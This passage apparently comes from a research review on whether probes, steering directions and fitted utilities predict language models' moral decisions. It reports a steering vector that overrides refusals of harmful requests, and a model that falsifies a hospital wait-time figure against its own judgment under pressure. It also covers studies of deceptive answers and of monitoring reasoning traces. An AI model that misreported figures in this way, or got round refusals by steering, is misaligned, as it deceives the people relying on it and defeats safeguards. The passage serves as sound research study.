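| Other norms | 107 | Greeting / avoiding the host at a party; verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

The annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 3, and gave the pairs about other norms an average of 0.2. Every phrase appeared after the same two example sentences, once followed by "is morally" and once by "is". Before running any model on the new pairs, the researchers wrote down their hypotheses and how they would interpret each possible result.

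If the ten heads respond to moral content, they should have a larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms, with or without the word "morally". If they respond to any norm, their share should be the same for both kinds of pairs, with or without the word. If they respond to the word itself, their share should be large only when that word is present.

The second prediction held. With "morally" in the prompt, the heads' share on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on pairs about other norms (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without it, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). The researchers had decided in advance that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 would be too close to 1 to matter, and both intervals lie within that range. The heads also did not require the cue word, since without it they still had four to five times the share of ten random heads.

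The models also depend on these heads. Replacing the heads' output with its average removed a median of 23% of the preference for the better version on moral pairs with the cue, and 28% on pairs about other norms. On 400 everyday scenarios from ETHICS, a public benchmark the researchers had not written, the same replacement removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads.

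### A verdict, but not a specifically moral one

The heads seem to take part in evaluation generally, including of what is good or bad for someone, and not only in applying norms. They accounted for about a fifth more of the effect on pairs about norms than on descriptive pairs, which suggested at first that they respond to the judgment of conduct. However, the descriptive pairs were all about things, such as harvests. A follow-up used pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody is to blame, such as winning or losing a village raffle. Without the cue word, the heads' share of the effect on these pairs was the same as on pairs about norms. With the cue word, it was about halfway between their shares on norm pairs and descriptive pairs.

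A single direction also shifted all these judgments. Liga and colleagues took the difference in activations between acceptable and unacceptable versions of the pairs about other norms, and added it at three quarters of each model's depth. This raised the evaluation for moral, non-moral and descriptive pairs in all 14 models. A direction computed from moral pairs alone was much the same (cosine similarity 0.72 to 0.94). The valence-assent axis similarly affected several kinds of judgment. A probe fitted to separate right acts from wrong ones would probably find something close to Liga and colleagues' direction. It would read a verdict, but its score would also respond to non-moral cases such as a rude guest or a failed harvest.

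The models represent the moral standard separately. When the prompt ended in "is a matter of", every model gave the annotators' standard the highest probability in 81% to 92% of cases. In eight of the smaller models, the researchers also identified a direction associated with moral words. In seven of these, removing it weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2% to 11%, with less or no effect on other pairs. The representation of moral content therefore contributes only slightly to the verdict.

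The ten heads play the same part in a judgment whichever standard applies, yet a linear classifier could identify from their output which of the five standards a pair involved, with a median accuracy of 83%. A classifier fitted to the output of ten random heads also reached 83%. The moral category is so widely available in these models that finding it in a component with a probe is almost no evidence of what the component does.

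The category readout detects more than topic, though. Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of "twins" that share nearly all their words but differ in who bears the consequences, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and without fastening your own. With no further training, the classifier picked out the moral member in 90% of the pairs. The models' answers reflected the same distinction in 11 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt ending, showing a stronger preference for the better version when the harm was to others. The preference was weaker in none of the combinations.

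### Features that follow the cue word

Liga and colleagues applied the same tests to sparse-autoencoder features and got the opposite result. They used 14 trained autoencoders covering seven of the models, and selected the features that best separated moral prompts from neutral ones. These features responded more to the word "morally" than to moral content. The descriptive phrase "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" activated them almost as much as a moral phrase did. Across the 14 autoencoders, descriptive phrases produced 70% to 99% of the activation of moral ones when both included "morally". Without the word, the activation on moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its former level.

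"Ethically" at the end of the prompt worked about four fifths as well as "morally" in the same position, but "Morally speaking" at the beginning had hardly more effect than no cue at all. These features mostly detect a moral word at the token where the researchers read them. An interpretability researcher who found them with prompts ending in "morally" could easily have labelled them moral concepts.

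A second search, on the new pairs, found features that separate moral phrases from phrases about other norms. These moral features outnumbered the features that separate one kind of norm from another in 12 of the 14 autoencoders with the cue, but in only 3 without it. Removing the moral features weakened moral preferences by 5% to 10% in some of the smaller models, so a small part of what the autoencoders pick up does concern moral content.

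The evidence about features is weaker than the evidence about heads. The autoencoders reconstructed each prompt fairly well but missed most of the difference between the two versions of a pair, which is where a verdict should appear. The models may therefore represent a verdict that the autoencoders failed to capture.

The results for heads also have limits. Liga and colleagues used short English phrases, gave even the chat-trained models plain text to complete, and read the verdict from evaluative words. In a further test, they labeled the two versions of a pair A and B and had the model choose a letter. Removing the ten heads did more damage than removing any of the random sets in only 6 or 7 of the 14 models. A choice between options may therefore depend partly on other components, which matters for any attempt to connect moral judgments with preferences between tasks.

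### Does the setting of a dilemma select the features?

Real dilemmas come with a setting, such as a hospital or a railway, that supplies most of their vocabulary. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined which of the model's neurons are most active on 54 moral prompts. They used Transluce, a tool that ranks neurons by activity and gives each an AI-written description of what it responds to. The prompts included policy questions, role-plays and 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which diverting a trolley kills one person instead of five. Fifteen versions varied the means of diverting it, such as a lever, a laser sensor or a military order. The other sixteen kept the lever but varied who the people were.

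The researchers used a word list to classify the neurons' descriptions as related to ethics or not. About 5% of the neurons in each group of prompts had ethics-related descriptions. The highest-ranked of these typically came third in the trolley problems and ninth in the other prompts. Many of the other prominent descriptions matched the setting. Groups of neurons for railways were among the largest in the classic trolley problem, and a group for sports came first when the people on the tracks were sports fans. Changing the mechanism reordered the eight most active neurons somewhat more than changing the people did, although the researchers did not test the difference for significance.

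Dasdan and colleagues propose that a prompt's surface vocabulary determines which family of features is most prominent, and the model then works out its answer within that frame. They call this frame-conditioned moral computation and offer it as a hypothesis alongside four alternatives. Feature descriptions may rank highly just because they share words with the prompt. Medical knowledge may be a proper part of reasoning about a medical dilemma. The model may mainly be comparing five deaths with one, whatever the setting. It may also have learned to be cautious when a question sets named groups against each other, which would explain why it was less confident in several versions about identity.

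One pattern suggests that ethics-related neurons don't simply respond to moral vocabulary. In a prompt that asked the model to rank the moral foundations, and was full of moral vocabulary, the highest-ranked ethics-related neuron was 78th. In the trolley problems, which contain almost none of the words on the list, such neurons ranked near the top. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that these neurons rank higher when a prompt describes concrete harm to identifiable people, not when it contains moral words.

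The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and its authors describe it as exploratory. They kept one response per prompt and took the neuron rankings and the answers from different runs, so they could not relate a particular verdict to the activity behind it. They had no matched non-moral prompts to show whether 5% is a lot, and relabelling a single neuron changes the ranking results. Cue words also affect the word list, which counts "safety" and "harm" as ethical and so classified a group of neurons for rescue operations and safety measures as ethics-related.

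Most importantly, they did not intervene on any neuron, so the railway neurons may shape the verdict or may be active only because the prompt mentions rails. A stronger test would move the dilemma from a railway to a hospital, keep the stakes identical, and check whether the verdict changes. If it did, suppressing the neurons for the hospital setting should change it back.

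## Do the readouts predict what a model does in new dilemmas?

A probe would be most useful if it could predict a model's choice before the model made it, in a situation unlike those used to fit the probe. The table lists five kinds of test, from easiest to hardest. In the hardest ones, researchers have mostly tested utilities fitted to a model's answers rather than scores read from its activations.

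| New situation | Example | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| New items of the same kind | Unseen tasks from the same datasets | Activations and fitted utilities |
| New topics | Maths problems, after a fit without maths | Activations |
| New dilemmas from another source | Cheating in an exam, after a fit on a different collection | Activations, but only by steering |
| Free-form answers | Naming a painting to save from a fire | Fitted utilities; activations only by steering |
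| Actions with effort or consequences | Writing a better essay so that a cause gets funding | Fitted utilities |

Probes pass the two easiest tests, since Gilg and colleagues' probes lost only a little accuracy on topics they were not trained on. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* also tested its probes on unseen scenarios, but those probes predict which ethical theory a reasoning step draws on, not what the model chooses.

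Fitted utilities also carry over to gambles. Mazeika and colleagues had models compare options such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and fitted a utility to each gamble. In decision theory, a gamble's utility should equal the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If $100 has a utility of 1.2 and nothing has a utility of 0.2, the gamble should have a utility of 0.7. The gap between the fitted and predicted values shrank as models became more capable. The two values were also close when models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the weighted average of the utilities of individual candidates winning. But these tests still asked models which of two options they preferred.

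### A direction from past deeds

*Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) took a moral direction from one set of decisions and applied it to another. The researchers told the model that it was a character such as Alex, mentioned something Alex had done the week before, and asked for a decision. In one prompt, a utility company has credited Alex with €30 by mistake, and the model must decide whether to return all, half or none of it. The past deed was good, neutral or bad, and unrelated to the decision. The researchers took the deeds from a public collection that people had rated, and wrote 120 decisions with a language model's help.

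The deeds alone changed some choices. Gemma 2 9B gave the most moral action a probability 15.4 percentage points higher after a good deed than after a bad one, while OLMo 2 1B's choices hardly changed.

The researchers estimated the direction d by running each prompt once with a good deed and once with a neutral one, and averaging the difference in activations over 180 pairings of deeds and decisions. They also rotated the letters A, B and C among the three actions so that d wouldn't favour a letter. They computed d at two positions, the end of the deed and the end of the prompt, and at every layer but the last. They used 60 further pairings to choose the position and layer where steering worked best in both directions, and kept another 120 for the final test.

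On those 120, the activation's projection onto d was higher for the good deed than for the neutral one in 71% to 93% of pairings, depending on the model. The researchers then steered the models on prompts that contained neutral deeds, adding or subtracting a multiple of d about 10% as long as a typical activation. Adding d made the most moral action more likely, by up to 17.1 points, and subtracting d made it less likely, by up to 16.4. The change was statistically significant in 14 of 16 tests (eight models, each steered both ways). A direction built from pleasant events with no moral content usually had less effect.

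The decisions fall into four domains: care, fairness, honesty and responsibility. La Cava and Tagarelli left out one domain at a time when they estimated d, then steered decisions from the omitted domain. Steering worked in both directions in seven of the eight models. They reused the position and layer selected in the main experiment, which made the test a little easier.

They also applied the original direction, without refitting, to 200 items from Moral Stories, a collection of short, human-written situations, each with one action that follows a norm and one that breaks it. In one item, Alex needs an A in a history exam and can either study all night or hide note cards in a sleeve. Steering worked in both directions in five of the eight models when measured by probability, and in six when measured by log odds. The two measures can differ a lot because, when a model is almost certain, a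 large change in odds can be a small change in probability. In the main experiment, steering Qwen 2.5 7B toward the moral action multiplied the odds of that action by about 12 but raised its probability by only 0.8 percentage points. The Moral Stories prompts still began with a deed from the original collection, so only the decisions were new.

### Why a successful push is not a forecast

These experiments don't show that the direction can forecast a choice. The projections show which deed was in the prompt, which the researchers already knew. Steering shows that a large enough change along the direction alters the choice. To show that the direction can forecast choices, researchers would have to find that models choose the moral action more often in dilemmas where the projection is higher without steering.

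A direction that is very effective for steering a model's choices can still predict them very poorly. Suppose the log odds of returning the money are 0.5s + r, where s is the projection onto the direction and r is the contribution of everything else. Across dilemmas, s has a standard deviation of 0.2 and r has a standard deviation of 2. If the two are independent, s correlates with the log odds at only 0.1/√(0.1² + 2²), or about 0.05. But adding 4 to s raises the log odds by 2, enough to raise the probability of returning the money from 50% to 88%.

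OLMo 2 7B comes close to this pattern. The good deed had a higher projection than the neutral one in 75% of pairings, but the good deeds raised the probability of the moral action by only 0.9 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In seven of the eight models, the projections best separated good deeds from neutral ones at a different layer from the one La Cava and Tagarelli selected for steering.

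Gilg and colleagues report that steering with Gemma's preference vector can override refusals of harmful requests and stop the model from raising ethical concerns about long prompts. Both are free-form behaviors, very different from choosing between two tasks, but we can't infer from this result whether the vector's score without steering would predict which requests Gemma refuses.

### Answering without a menu

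Mazeika and colleagues tested whether fitted utilities predict answers that a model writes in its own words. For example, they asked models which one painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. They then checked whether each answer was the option with the highest utility for that model. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, and smaller models less often.

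This result is better than it looks next to the 92% accuracy on pairs, because picking the best of several options is harder than picking the better of two. Suppose a model prefers its favourite of five paintings to each of the others by odds of 4 to 1, so that it picks the favourite from a pair 80% of the time. If the same odds hold when it chooses among all five, it will pick the favourite with probability 4/(4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 50%.

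Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions, but agreement between two sets of answers is weaker evidence than that conclusion needs. A model might rank Titian's *Europa* first in comparisons, and also name it in a free-form answer, because people write about it more than about the museum's other paintings. The free-form question is also still about preference, and the answer has no consequences. The researchers tested the fitted utilities here but not their probe, so we don't know whether activations would have predicted the same answers.

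### Advice, refusals and accuracy

A stricter test measures behavior when nobody asks the model what it prefers. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) measured five frontier models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients, then observed the models in separate conversations.

When a user asked which of two recipients to support, the models' advice closely followed their own rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This question is close to asking for the preference again, and the prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective. Refusals are more informative, because a model that declines to answer isn't ranking anything. All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83).

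The link mostly disappeared when Slama and colleagues tested how well the models performed tasks. They told the models that correct answers to reading-comprehension questions would win the user money to donate to a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. In one of the two models with a positive result, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipient to 89.5% for the most preferred. On harder tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

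### Writing for a preferred cause

Reading comprehension leaves little room for extra effort, since an answer is either right or wrong. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used writing tasks, where effort can make a visible difference, to test the same seven models whose fitted utilities had predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

For each model, the researchers took one outcome from the top third of the fitted ranking and one from the bottom third in each of four domains, such as animals or policies. The model then did the same task twice, once for each outcome. Both prompts described a competition whose sponsor would fund the outcome if the model's entry won, and they differed only in the outcome. Outcomes included saving 60 giant pandas and curing 1,000 people from a particular country of a terminal illness. The tasks were essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical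 incidents, and translations from Chinese to English. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes. The full experiment had 8,400 pairs.

If the models worked harder for outcomes they preferred, the entries written for those outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear gain.

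The judges might simply have been unable to notice a difference. The researchers therefore used the same procedure with other changes to the prompt:

| Prompt for the first entry | Prompt for the second entry | First entry won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make the greatest possible effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
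| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The effort instruction produced a clear gain in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also measurably changed the texts, for example by making incident reports about 66 words longer, whereas a preferred outcome added fewer than two words. The null result for preferred outcomes is fairly precise, with a confidence interval that extends to at most 3.6 points above chance, compared with 26.8 for the effort instruction.

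### Replies in defence of preferences

The paper concludes that these preferences don't act as desires that motivate behavior. Entries did not win more often when the gap in utility was larger, and the models did not write better as the outcome's utility rose, compared with a contest where nothing was at stake. These results count against the objection that the preferences are real but the stakes were too low.

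The prospect of a preferred outcome still made no difference to the quality of the essays when the researchers repeated the task and let the models reason first. This counts against another reply, that the models had no chance to work out that better writing would help bring about the outcome they preferred. An incentive, unlike an effort instruction, requires the model to make that inference itself.

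The models might also have disbelieved the story about a sponsor. Harmful outcomes lowered the quality of the writing in the same kind of contest, which is some evidence against this. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so a model could respond to harmful words whether or not it believed that anyone would fund the project.

The most plausible defence is that training has separated what a model prefers from how hard it works. A surgeon may care far more about one patient than another and still operate equally well on both. Slama and colleagues similarly suggest that helpfulness training may outweigh a model's preferences when it does a task for a user. Preferences would then show up in what a model picks or refuses, but not in the quality of its work.

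*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some support for this. It asked models to rate their motivation for single tasks and, in separate sessions, to choose one of two tasks and carry it out. The more strongly a model's ratings favoured a task, the more likely the model was to choose it. When a model made the same choice twice, the chosen task had a rating 12 points higher on average.

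This defence lets us keep the word "preference", but it narrows what a preference can predict. Even a model's choices don't always predict its other choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences from dedicated questions with choices in games where a player's own payoff conflicts with other goals. Without a persona prompt, the models' answers suggested more concern for other people and the environment than their moves in the games did. Choices in one game helped predict choices in another, so utilities probably predict best when researchers fit them to situations similar to the new one.

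A probe fitted to utilities from a questionnaire would presumably have the same limits as those utilities. It might do better on activations from the competition prompt, which contains both the outcome and the writing task, but the incentive experiment didn't test this.

### Judging one way and acting another

A moral probe could read a model's verdict perfectly and still mispredict what the model does, because a model may act against its own verdict. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how often models do this, using their answers and option probabilities rather than activations.

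The study has 248 scenarios, each in two versions. One version asks which option a person should choose, and the other puts the model in that person's place. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office. The average emergency-room wait was 38 minutes, but a bonus that pays for Dana's job depends on a figure below 30. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged that Dana should report the true figure. When it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

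Reblitz-Richardson focused on scenarios where OLMo-3 gave a stable judgment and was at least sometimes tempted to break the norm. In 19% of these, the model usually took an option it had judged wrong. This fell to 10% when the pressure was removed from the scenario, and rose to 58% under a prompt instructing it to do wrong. The difference between the scenarios with and without pressure is borderline, since its confidence interval reaches zero. A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities of the options, showed a small difference of 5.4 points (2.1 to 8.6).

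How well a model's verdict predicts its action also depends on the model's training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a gap between judgment and action under pressure, but the study detected none in Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same base model. A probe that predicts actions well in one model could therefore fail in the other, even if both represent the verdict in the same way.

### Does deliberation break the forecast?

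Part of the gap between OLMo-3's judgments and its actions arose because the model could reason before judging but had to act immediately. When OLMo-3 and Llama reasoned about the stakes before acting, their choices moved back toward their own judgments. Deliberation would therefore make a model's considered verdict a better predictor of its choices and its immediate inclination a worse one. The exception was that reasoning still moved OLMo-3 toward following a written rule when doing so would harm someone who wasn't present.

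*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers models give immediately with those they give after reasoning, using dilemmas in which honesty requires a sacrifice. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The models, which included Gemma 3 and Qwen-3, had to recommend one of two options. They favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately. Reasoning made honesty more likely, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect.

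When the researchers reworded a dilemma, sampled the reasoning again or added noise to the activations, deceptive answers often became honest, but honest answers seldom became deceptive. Early forecasts of honesty should therefore be fairly reliable, but early forecasts of deception should often be wrong. Reasoning also turned deceptive answers into honest ones in different dilemmas for different models, so where one model's answers change is a poor guide to where another's will.

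Reading a model's reasoning helps only partly in predicting its decision. Yuan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash samples of Gemma's reasoning, cut off just before the decision, and asked it to predict the recommendation. It was right for about 97% of the traces that ended in honesty and 53% of those that ended in deception. Gemini therefore missed nearly half of the deceptive cases, but it was usually right when it predicted deception. With 100 traces of each kind, it would have predicted deception 56 times and been right 53 times. The paper calls the 53% accuracy chance level, which understates how informative the traces are.

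Probes can predict some decisions before a model begins reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to predict whether a model would call a tool, such as a function that sets the volume. Just before the first word of reasoning, the probes had an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of two models and two benchmarks. These early predictions agreed with predictions from the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. But calling a tool is not a choice between values. It depends largely on whether a suitable tool is available, and the prompt lists the tools. In a dilemma with strong considerations on both sides, the decision may depend much more on the reasoning.

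When a decision becomes readable also depends on how the model has learned to decide. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied decisions about whether to intervene or abstain. When the model answered without reasoning, a probe could read its decision from the prompt almost perfectly (0.997). When the model reasoned first, the probe did little better than a text baseline for most of the reasoning, but its score rose to 0.976 by the end.

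Probes applied partway through the reasoning can also detect the option the model is about to mention rather than the one it will choose. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that such probes often recovered the upcoming option far more accurately than the final answer. For example, if the model is about to write "Accepting the praise would save the raise, but", the activation has to carry information about accepting the praise, even if the model ends up recommending honesty. The paper also reports a setting where the final answer was the stronger signal, so researchers need to check which signal is stronger for each model and task.

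### Comparing a probe with simply asking

To test whether a probe is useful for forecasting, researchers could record its score after the model reads an unseen dilemma but before it reasons and acts. They could then compare the score with the model's action, and with the model's own prediction from a separate conversation. No published study appears to have done all of this for choices between values. The existing evidence comes from probes tested on familiar kinds of choice, steering experiments that don't involve forecasting, and behavioral studies that don't use activations.

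Asking the model is the obvious alternative to reading its activations, because it is easy and works on models whose activations are not public. The motivation ratings can predict choices between tasks, but asking may work less well for a model's character in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asks models in how many of 100 similar situations they would take a given action, and its subtitle describes what language models say about themselves as "generic". If so, a model's forecast may describe chatbots in general better than it describes that model.

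A fair comparison would also need a text-encoder baseline, and it should look at which dilemmas each method gets wrong, not just how many. Suppose that in 100 dilemmas with two options each, a model predicts its own choice correctly in 85, and a probe predicts that choice correctly in 80, including 10 of the 15 that the model gets wrong. The two would then disagree in 25 dilemmas, and the model's prediction would be wrong in 40% of those, compared with about 7% of the dilemmas where they agree.
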